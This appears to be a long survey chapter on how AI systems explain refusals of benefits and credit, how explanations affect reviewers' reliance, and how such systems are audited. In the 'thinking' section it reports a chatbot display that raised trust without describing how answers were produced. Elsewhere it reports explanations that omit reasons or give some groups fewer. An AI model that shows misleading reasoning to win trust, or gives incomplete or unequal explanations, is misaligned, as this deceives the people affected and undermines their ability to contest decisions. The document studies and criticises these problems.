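Only 34 cases had four or more reasons, so the last row is less certain than the others. Arunkumar reran three commercial models with more reasoning effort on those cases. All three had scored 76% the first time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93% and GPT-6 Luna to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

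### Checking that the reasons are true doesn't help

An organisation might review its letters by checking that the reasons are correct. Arunkumar measured how well such checks identify explanations that would get the refusal reversed if the person acted on them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When small open models explained refusals that had one reason, checking that the explanation cited a rule that really applied scored 0.93, but this fell to 0.49 for refusals that had several reasons. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the person refused even after acting on them.

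Using a language model as the reviewer didn't solve this. Three models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. They scored higher when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, though the scores varied from 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.67 for one of the others. A deployer that uses a model to review letters should therefore ask it whether the named changes would lead to approval, and first test it on cases where the deployer already knows the answer.

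Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, found a similar weakness when models both made and explained decisions. They examined whether a model's reasoning covered all the grounds the rules required. In one example, two answers correctly reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline, although a waiver had excused it, while the second notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. On average across six models, 40.2% of correct decisions had incomplete justifications. The best of 18 existing evaluators scored 57% at spotting these, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator the researchers trained for the task scored 69%.

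A justification can be incomplete by their standard and still help the applicant, since one shared fact may be enough to reverse a refusal. In Arunkumar's study, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete.

### Which prompts help, and does the advice work?

The simplest remedy was to ask the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations also became longer, and those from most of the small models included more facts unrelated to the refusal.

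Surprisingly, asking a model to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models Arunkumar tested this way. The models could often list the other reasons when asked for all of them, but asking for advice didn't get them to.

Models also need to be given the rules. Without them, the score of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. An assistant that explains the decisions of a system it can't inspect will therefore often mislead people about what to do.

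Recourse validity is a generous test because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it recommends a different change. Arunkumar also carried out the advice as written and ran the decision again. With the prompt about what needed to change, the three small models' advice led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid. When 13 models addressed their explanations to the person, the advice worked between 8% and 56% of the time. The strongest models weren't part of this test, so their advice may be better.

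### When nothing the person can change would help

Some refusals rest on facts that nobody can reasonably ask the person to change, such as citizenship or a conviction that bars them for life. Among refusals with several reasons, such facts alone were enough for a refusal in 45% of food assistance cases, 70% of student aid cases and 86% of public housing cases.

These percentages count every possible combination of facts once, so a rare lifetime ban has the same weight as an ordinary income problem. Among real applicants, the share could be far lower. The programs also simplify the law. For example, the food assistance rules cover only people who live alone.

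Still, some real applicants are in this position and need to know it. A person who learns that no change will help can check whether the record is wrong, or at least avoid spending money on the other obstacles. Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models tell people when no change will help.

The problem also affects scoring models. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on public credit data and worked out which changes would get each refused applicant approved. With a simple model trained on data from the scoring company FICO, 41.0% of those refused could be approved by changing one factor, and 36.8% had to change several together. For the remaining 22.2%, no possible change would work.

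The researchers then produced lists like those many American lenders send, with the four factors that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, no factor would reverse the refusal if the applicant changed it alone. Much of this was unavoidable, since 59% of the applicants could not have reversed the refusal by changing any single factor. But among the other 41%, only a little over half of the SHAP lists and fewer than a fifth of the LIME lists included a factor that would.

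### Do some groups get worse explanations?

Even if an assistant's explanations are useful on average, they may be less useful to some groups than to others. For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 pairs of scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The scenarios in each pair differed only in what they suggested about the person's gender, race, age or religion, mostly through the name. The prompt stated the decision, and five models explained it, giving 400 pairs of explanations.

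On average, the two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words and 3.7 distinct reasons. Veldanda reports effect sizes (here, the average gap divided by its standard deviation) of 0.457 for length, 0.675 for tone, 0.810 for hedging words such as "might", and 0.856 for reading level. By the usual conventions, these range from small to large.

They are weak evidence of unequal treatment, however, because they don't show which person got the longer or warmer text. Any two explanations will differ a little, and the study had no comparison pairs in which both names came from the same group. Some of the gap may be a difference that changing any word in the prompt would produce.

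The differences that show which group scored higher are more informative, and most are small. On average, explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more reasons. In the religious comparison, which used only eight scenarios, explanations for people with Muslim names contained 1.55 fewer reasons on average than those for people with Christian names and were about half a school grade harder to read. These four results were the only significant ones out of 25, and chance alone would produce about one. There were no significant differences by race or age, or in tone.

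Being given fewer reasons could matter a lot to someone with several obstacles to overcome. But Veldanda's software counted reasons by grouping similar sentences, without checking whether the reasons were true or useful, and no people rated the explanations. An auditor could combine the two studies into a better test by changing only the name on a file with several reasons for refusal and checking whether the explanation still covers them all.

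If a deployer finds a gap, a simple instruction may not close it. Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, tone or reading level. Choosing another model might help more, since the average gap in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and about 13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

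### Compute the reasons and let the assistant word them

When written rules decide a case, the program that applies them can list every reason for a refusal, and the assistant only has to turn that list into a readable letter. Arunkumar tested this with three small models. For refusals with several reasons, the models gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 40% of the time without the full list and an average of 95% of the time with it.

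The weakest of the three reached only 87%, so the deployer should compare each letter with the list before sending it. The deployer can also test any advice in the letter by running it through the program. This approach should reduce inequality between groups, because letters to two people with the same facts would start from the same list of reasons, although the wording could still vary.

A weaker alternative is to let the assistant write freely and then check the letter against the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for food assistance in California. A language model translated the regulations into logic, and a solver, a program that detects contradictions, compared them with the explanations that agencies had given in 50 real cases. In one case, the agency had ended a person's benefits because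 their income of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit, and the solver accepted the explanation.

Overall, the system gave the right verdict about 98% of the time, though it was less reliable at identifying which provision was involved. But the test was easy, because each case depended on a single provision and the researchers created the faulty examples by reversing the outcome, which put a reason for refusing someone beside an approval. The housing family's letter would probably pass this kind of check, because having too many assets is a lawful ground for refusal.

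For a scoring model, Cheon and colleagues propose computing which factors would help. They score each factor by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approved} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

$A_j(x)$ is the set of changes the applicant $x$ could make to factor $j$, including any knock-on effects, and $f$ is the model. In the paper's example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

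A letter based on these scores would also have to give the direction and size of the change. One applicant in the study, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have been approved by changing only their income, but only by reducing it by at least 581. A notice that just listed "income" would have led them to try to raise it. A result like that also suggests the lender should fix the model.

Cheon and colleagues would withhold this kind of explanation from people whom no change could help. An American lender, however, must give the main reasons for a refusal whether or not the applicant can act on them. It could send the computed changes alongside those reasons.

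Some evidence suggests that people can use computed advice that a chatbot puts into words. In *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025), 34 people without technical knowledge of AI used a chatbot that drew on counterfactual explanations from a model of heart disease risk. All but two successfully completed a task on how a sample patient could lower their risk, taking about three minutes on average. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so it can't show how much the chatbot helped. Only 29% of those new to chatbots checked the advice against the charts provided, compared with 65% of the more experienced users. Many applicants may trust a letter just as readily, which makes it more important for the deployer to check the letter.

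### Costs and objections

To compute the reasons, somebody has to turn the rules into code and update it when the law changes. If the code is wrong, the refusal will be unlawful even though the letter accurately states the program's reasons for it. Some rules also require judgement. A program can report that an official recorded the family's home as suitable, but only the official can explain why a two-hour journey to work isn't a hardship.

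A full list may also be too long to be useful, and the official commentary on American credit notices suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A letter could begin with the smallest set of changes that would reverse the refusal, then list all the reasons, for anyone who wants to dispute them.

A more serious objection is that people will cheat once they know the rules. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a score used to select households for social programmes in Colombia. When local officials received the formula, a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, a 2024 working paper, found that households in the country of Georgia manipulated their own scores to get past a benefit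 threshold.

Both cases involve a score with a cut-off, where a small false statement can be worth a lot of money. They are a good argument for verifying what people report, but a weaker one for leaving reasons out of letters about housing or food assistance, because those rules are already public and anyone planning to cheat can read them. The housing regulation addresses one obvious trick by counting assets that a family has recently given away. A family that really does put its home up for sale has complied with the rule.

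The objection is stronger for fraud detection and computer security, where the rules are often secret. Arunkumar accepts that listing every reason for blocking someone's access could help an attacker probe the system. For benefits, Arunkumar recommends that a letter list every reason or at least state that more than one applies. With even that short warning, the housing family would have known to ask about the other reasons before spending time and money on its assets.

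## Do explanations help people judge AI advice better?

Loan officers and caseworkers also read explanations, often before a decision, when they have to choose whether to follow an AI system's advice. Many designers assume that a stated reason will help them catch the system's mistakes. Experiments give this assumption little support, partly because an explanation can succeed in one way and fail in another. Researchers have measured at least four outcomes:

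- **Understanding:** the loan officer can say how the system reached its advice and what it would do with a different application.
- **Trust:** the officer regards the system as competent and dependable. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire.
- **Correct reliance:** the officer accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. In policing, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, describe this as neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them.
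- **A sense of fair treatment:** the applicant feels that the lender dealt with them properly, whatever the result.

An officer who trusts the system more will probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad, so higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

### What an explanation adds to the advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, by 0.52 standard deviations across about 4,600 participants. Most of that gain came from the advice. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations across about 7,700 participants, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

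Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the difference between explanation types was not significant.

A larger analysis looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. Haag's comparison of explained and unexplained advice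 is better evidence of the effect of the explanation itself.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a modest correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust across 90 studies, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

### Ten loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) shows that an explanation can change what people do without making them more accurate. In its experiment, 306 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time.

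One group saw only the advice. A second could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Two groups received the same kinds of explanation from a scripted chatbot, which also asked one of these groups to examine the reasons for their first answer. The last group could question an assistant built on GPT-4.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the advice | Switched when the advice was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong | Overall accuracy |
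|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot that raised their own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. All four explanation groups were significantly worse at keeping a correct answer, while only the group with the basic scripted chatbot was significantly better at accepting a correction. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant.

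Every group scored below the 70% that participants would have achieved by always following the advice, so relying on it more is not always a mistake. But for a lender that employs a human reviewer to catch the model's errors, the fall from 57% to 11% is the most worrying result, because a reviewer who always agrees with the model will catch none of them.

The paper's abstract states that conversational explanations improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the statistical tests don't support this. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. The researchers also compared the three facts each participant considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking less closely than those of the other groups that received explanations.

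Participants with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot found the system more understandable and predictable than those who saw only advice, but not significantly more reliable or competent. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

### When checking costs less than trusting

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had already found that explanations could lead people to defer to an AI system instead of examining its suggestions, according to a summary in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). The same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that interfaces that forced people to think, for instance by making them answer before they saw the advice, reduced over-reliance. But answering first isn't a sufficient safeguard, since everyone in the loan experiment did so.

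In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a reason for the mixed results. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises it, explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Their experiments used mazes. If an AI system only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also highlights the route, the person can just check whether the route crosses a wall.

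In simplified form, a person will check the advice when

$$c < \min(d,\; pL)$$

where $c$ is the effort of checking with the explanation, $d$ is the effort of doing the whole task, $p$ is the chance the person gives to the advice being wrong, and $L$ is what a mistake would cost them. An explanation helps if it makes $c$ small enough. The loss that matters here is the reviewer's own, so a wrong refusal may cost the applicant a home and the official very little.

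This may explain the loan results. SHAP values show which facts moved the model's score, but not whether the applicant will repay. A reviewer who knows income counted for a lot still has to judge the whole application, so the explanation saves little work. If an assistant instead reports two missed payments and links to the bank statement, the reviewer can check the claim in seconds.

Other findings fit this account. In an experiment described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, whereas clickable sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. Long explanations also take more effort to check. Links let an official verify what a summary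 includes, but they don't show what it left out.

People can also trust AI too little. In the question-answering task in *AI, Take the Wheel*, people missed useful AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled in only 1.7%. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, using their persuasive effect to reduce unjustified doubt. A lender using this approach would have to know that the doubt was unjustified, which is difficult before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay.

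### Reading too much into an explanation

Someone can read an explanation correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. The participants examined SHAP values, a counterfactual, and charts showing how one applicant's score would change as a single fact varied.

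Participants generally understood what each explanation displayed. When a question went beyond what the explanation showed, they rarely said they couldn't tell and made assumptions instead. Four people thought SHAP values showed whether raising the value of a particular fact would help the applicant, which they don't. Seven assumed that the facts changed in the counterfactual were the most important in the original decision.

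Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told participants why the earlier explanation couldn't answer their question.

Xuan and colleagues then built an assistant, the Explanation Navigator, that works in four steps:

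1. A language model identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It compares the question with a written record of what the explanation on the screen can and can't show.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the assistant tells the person why.
4. The language model chooses a suitable method from a fixed list, an ordinary program runs it on the actual scoring model, and the language model describes the result.

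The figures and charts therefore come from the scoring model, not the language model. The language model can still choose the wrong method or describe a result badly, so a deployer would need to test its wording as well.

The researchers tested the design with 316 online participants. Some saw only an explanation, some used a chatbot that performed the first three steps, and some used the full Navigator. After studying two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without help. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

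| Explanation shown | No chatbot | Chatbot that stated the limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Charts varying one fact | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With SHAP values, the Navigator's users got 80.4% of the answerable questions right, compared with 67.6% for people without a chatbot, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of the first two applicants. Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

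The study measured how well people understood an explanation, not whether they made better decisions. The GPT-4 assistant in the loan experiment also ran real explanation methods, yet its users were the least likely to keep a correct answer. Genuine figures therefore don't prevent over-reliance. Stating the limits might help, but Xuan and colleagues didn't test whether it made people more critical of the model's advice.

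### Chatbots that show their thinking

Many chatbots display some "thinking" before they answer. How this text affects readers is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied those effects in *Watching AI Think*, with 234 online participants in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling.

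One group first saw a short statement about the chatbot's expertise for five seconds. Another saw a statement about its empathy, and a third saw none. The researchers had GPT-4o write these statements. They used the same prompt to generate the advice for all three groups, so any difference in ratings came from what people saw before the advice.

The statement about expertise raised scores for "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. "Understanding" here means that participants felt the chatbot understood them. The statement about empathy made the chatbot seem warmer. Neither statement significantly affected how competent participants thought the chatbot was or whether they felt it treated them with respect.

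One participant took the display as confirmation that the chatbot used reliable sources, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to emphasise reliable knowledge. Some participants reported being more willing to follow the advice, but the study didn't measure whether they followed it. Others found the displays fake or patronising.

This is only indirect evidence about loan or benefit decisions, because participants were seeking personal advice and no official was reviewing a case. But it shows that a provider can raise trust with a sentence that doesn't describe how the chatbot produced its answer. A deployer should therefore not treat higher trust ratings as evidence that visible thinking helps staff judge advice.

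### Do the results apply to officials?

Paid online participants may behave differently from officials, who have training, heavy caseloads and responsibility for real people. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that the experiments largely overlook realistic decision-making. Participants with the GPT-4 assistant took 62 minutes on average to finish the loan study, including its questionnaires, and few caseworkers could spend that long on ten applications.

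Experiments with officials have produced different results. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested AI recommendations on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these may reject a bad recommendation that an online participant would accept, but they may also reject a good one that conflicts with a prejudice.

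Research with child welfare workers also shows that officials don't always defer to AI advice. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which caseworkers knew the limits of their prediction tools. Some overrode bad recommendations, and others changed the information they entered to get a different result.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) directly compares citizens and officials, although it didn't test explanations. Citizens acting as decision-makers followed algorithmic advice more readily when it matched stereotypes. The researchers didn't find this pattern when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil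 servants more alert to bias. Officials elsewhere, or the same officials years later, might behave more like the citizens.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, though this result is exploratory too. So a deployer can't assume that its own staff would show the same drop from 57% to 11%. But the police study gives no reason to expect explanations to work better on officials. An agency could test its own staff by adding known errors to the advice on test cases and counting how many the staff catch with and without explanations.

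### How citizens see explained decisions

Online volunteers are more like the people affected by these decisions, since most of them aren't specialists either, but volunteers lose nothing when an imaginary application fails. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) presented people with imaginary cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. The experiment tested whether people found a decision more trustworthy when the algorithm was open to inspection and when it came with an explanation.

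*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* found that explanations increased perceived trustworthiness. According to the paper's page in FORRT's atlas of replications, Fang and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 and also found that openness to inspection mattered, which the original study had not found.

The content of an explanation may matter less to people than receiving one. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests that citizens may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. An earlier summary of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), reports that explanations greatly increased trust, with little difference between types. In a second experiment with 1,005 people, telling them what else they could do had a smaller effect.

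These experiments measured trust, which is related to feeling fairly treated but isn't the same thing. Someone can trust an agency's software and still resent how the agency treated them. The results also suggest that agencies have less incentive to explain decisions accurately, because if almost any explanation raises trust, a vague or wrong one can win people's confidence.

### Explanations for people who aren't checking the AI

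Judging explanations by accuracy overlooks what they do for the person affected. A government that refuses someone a visa owes them reasons because the decision affects their life and because they need those reasons to contest it. The CJEU relied on the need to contest decisions when it interpreted the GDPR. An explanation can serve both purposes even if it never helps an official catch a mistake, so the small gains in Haag's analysis aren't an argument for withholding reasons from applicants.

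The argument from respect requires the explanation to be true. Giving someone a false reason doesn't treat them as able to judge the decision, even if they feel satisfied. Atf and Lewis draw on a distinction between "trust enforcement" and "trust empowerment". Trust enforcement uses selected information to make people trust a system. Respect for the applicant supports only trust empowerment, which gives people the relevant information and lets them decide.

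Researchers could test whether explanations help people contest decisions by giving them refusals that contain errors and counting how many find the error and get it corrected. The experiments described here didn't do this. The results from Xuan and colleagues suggest that many people would misread the explanation and might challenge or change the wrong thing. A refusal letter with SHAP values could reduce that risk by stating that the listed facts affected this score, but the list doesn't show which changes would reverse the decision.

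## How is an ethical audit designed?

To judge an AI system fairly, an auditor has to decide in advance what to examine and what would count as a good result.

Suppose a housing agency uses a program to apply its admission rules and an AI assistant to write the refusal letters. Auditors would set the scope, choose principles, turn them into questions, gather evidence, run tests, report the findings and follow up on them. Published methods divide this work in different ways. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no agreed definition. Some laws and policies use "audit" to mean an organisation's assessment of itself, while others use it to mean a rigorous review by independent outsiders.

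### Setting the scope

The safest scope for an audit is the whole decision, from application to appeal. If the agency asked for an audit of the assistant alone, the auditor would check the letters but not the program that refuses people, and could miss a coding error in the asset limit. An audit that also covered the program would still leave out the officials who record whether a family's home is suitable.

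Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, propose a framework for national audit offices, which check how governments spend public money. When designing an audit, auditors ask whether the system stands alone or is part of a larger one, whether the organisation bought or built it, and whether it uses generative AI such as a language model. The depth of the audit depends on the risk. Reviewing documents may be enough for a minimal-risk system, but a high-risk one calls for an assessment of the model itself.

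Auditors often rely on the organisation to tell them which systems it has. For its 2021 report *Understanding algorithms*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked ministries to submit their most representative predictive and prescriptive algorithms. It did not check whether their lists were complete. A ministry could leave out an embarrassing system, or might not know that its staff use a general-purpose assistant. Auditors can find some omitted systems by checking purchasing records and interviewing staff.

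### Choosing the principles

Most lists of principles overlap but group the principles differently. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) has eight: wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, uses four (privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and robustness and security) and adds a separate group of questions on governance.

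How the questions are grouped can affect what an auditor notices. The Australian list gives contestability, or whether people can challenge a decision, its own heading. The Norwegian auditors ask about it under privacy, so someone who used only their transparency questions would miss it. For the housing agency, transparency and contestability belong together because the family needs the letter to decide whether to appeal.

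### Turning explainability into questions

An auditor can check a principle like "AI should be explainable" only after someone has broken it into specific parts. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* separates openness, which means giving people relevant information, from explainability, which means understanding how an input leads to a result. Norwegian law connects the two by requiring public bodies to give reasons for individual decisions, including the relevant rules and facts.

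The Norwegian auditors based their questions on the Dutch Court's framework and on a white paper by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The table lists the main transparency questions in shortened form, with the kind of evidence an auditor might seek at the housing agency.

| Question | Evidence at the housing agency |
|---|---|
| Do the owner, developer and user share a clear purpose for the algorithm? | The project plan, and separate interviews with managers, programmers and caseworkers |
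| Is there documentation of the design and implementation? | Technical documents for the program, and the instructions given to the assistant |
| Did anyone record the reasons for design choices? | Notes on how programmers interpreted unclear rules |
| Are the logic, impact and data "sufficiently clear to data subjects"? | A sample of letters, and interviews with people who received them |
| Do all stakeholders know what the system can and cannot do? | Staff training material and the agency's public website |
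| Is the algorithm explainable, and did anyone try to balance this against performance? | A comparison with simpler alternatives |
| Does the documentation include measures of quality? | Error rates for both the decisions and the letters |

"Data subjects" is the legal term for the people whose data an organisation uses.

An auditor who asked these questions would catch a careless agency but could miss the housing family's problem, because an agency could document everything and write clear letters that still mention only one of two obstacles. None of the questions directly tests whether an explanation is faithful, or whether acting on it could reverse the refusal. To test both, an auditor could pick 100 refusals at random, compare each letter with the program's list of reasons, and count the letters that leave one out.

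Brand and colleagues have a shorter set of transparency questions, one of which is whether people who interact with the AI can get clear information. The caseworker interacts with the assistant and the family doesn't, so the agency could satisfy the literal wording of this question while telling the family nothing. A better version would refer explicitly to the person affected by the decision.

Riksrevisjonen's auditors grade each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculate a percentage for each principle:

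$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of requirements and $s_i$ is the grade for requirement $i$. Suppose the agency gets a high grade on seven of eight transparency requirements and a low grade on whether applicants can understand the system. It scores 87.5%, although it has failed the people who most need an explanation. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level" and accepts that a low or medium grade may be enough for some systems. Readers should therefore look at the separate answers as well as the total.

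### What different kinds of access reveal

The auditor now has to check the agency's answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that the strength of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor can examine, and they compare three main kinds of access.

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. This is enough to show that changing an applicant's religion changes a recommendation, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications. Finding no such effect is weaker evidence, because the auditor may not have tried the inputs that would reveal one. The auditor also learns little about why a problem occurs or how to fix it.

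White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. The auditor can then search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures and check whether a little extra training brings out behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can work through a restricted connection or at a secure site if a company is worried about its trade secrets. Even full access to a language model doesn't give an auditor a readable list of the model's reasons, because researchers can only partly interpret its internal calculations.

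The third kind, called "outside-the-box" access, covers documents, code, training data, internal test results and conversations with the people who built the system. At the housing agency, this might show that a manager had told the assistant to keep each letter to one reason. An auditor who could only query the system would see the short letters but not the instruction.

To check the agency's letters, the auditor mainly needs the program's log of reasons. If the assistant itself recommended whom to refuse, no such log would exist, and the auditor would have good reason to ask for all three kinds of access.

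Auditors also need the skills to use that access. The UK's National Audit Office, which helped write the five-country white paper, says they need to understand machine learning, common programming languages and cloud services. It also warns that developers often focus on improving a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and legal compliance.

### Extra steps for language models

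A company may build a language model that hundreds of organisations then use for different purposes. For this reason Brand and colleagues adopt a three-layer method that Mökander and others proposed in 2023:

1. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its procedures and who is responsible for failures.
2. A model audit examines the model's abilities and limits after its initial training but before its release.
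3. An application audit examines a particular product built on the model, such as the housing agency's letter-writing assistant.

Mökander and colleagues intend the results of each layer to inform the other two. The housing agency can arrange only the third layer alone and depends on the model's developer for the first two. If the developer refuses to share its results, the agency's auditor should report that gap instead of assuming that the model is sound.

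Many assistants look up documents in a database before they answer, and Brand and colleagues recommend auditing that database too. An assistant that retrieves last year's asset limit will write incorrect letters even if its language model is good.

Brand and colleagues also describe a consistency test developed by Amirizaniani and colleagues. A second language model writes several versions of a question, a person checks them, and the auditor compares the audited model's answers. If the answers differ, the model is inconsistent. An assistant could give the housing family the same incomplete reason every time, so Brand and colleagues go too far when they treat similar answers as evidence of accuracy as well as stability.

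### A scoresheet for explanations

General audit frameworks include only a few questions about explanations. The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which organisations use to assess themselves, has just two: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it regularly asks users if they understand them. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, offer a more detailed tool. Before using it, the assessor identifies who needs explanations, what they need them for, and what could go wrong. The sheet then covers four subjects:

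- **Basic information:** whether the assessor can see the source code and training data, and can speak to the developers and to trusted experts in the field.
- **Veracity:** how reliably explanations match the system's real reasons, and what the developer did to ensure this.
- **Global explanations:** whether people can learn how the system works and how well it performs, including its risks and limits.
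- **Local explanations:** what the system can explain about a particular output, and whether it does so automatically.

For local explanations, the assessor ticks the kinds of question the system can answer. These include "why?", "why not?", "why this rather than that?", "what if?", "how to be?" (what would have to change to get a certain result) and "how to still be?" (what could change without affecting the result). The assessor also records whether explanations can adapt to different readers, allow follow-up questions, indicate confidence, and show how far they apply to other cases.

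Winikoff and colleagues tried the sheet on ChatGPT acting as a travel adviser for Wellington, New Zealand, and published the conversations. An assessor could use those conversations to fill in part of the sheet as follows.

| Item | What happened | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | ChatGPT had recommended a wine region, and cited its closeness, scenery and wineries | Yes |
| Why not? | It gave no reason for leaving out a gelato café, and praised the café instead. It did explain why the wine region was too far for a one-day trip without a car | Partly |
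| Why this rather than that? | It had chosen the cable car over a tour of Parliament, and replied that the tour might need more time and planning | Yes |
| What if? | It confirmed that a half-day visit left time for the cable car, and wrote a new plan | Yes |
| Follow-up questions | The user could keep asking | Yes |
| Confidence | The explanations didn't indicate how confident the system was | No |
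| Veracity | There was no information on any steps taken to make explanations match the real reasons | Not established |

Winikoff and colleagues expected ChatGPT to do badly and were surprised by the range of questions it could answer. They still concluded that its explanations are unreliable, because of the result in the last row. But they rated a simulated search-and-rescue system as reliable because it built its explanations from a log of what it had done.

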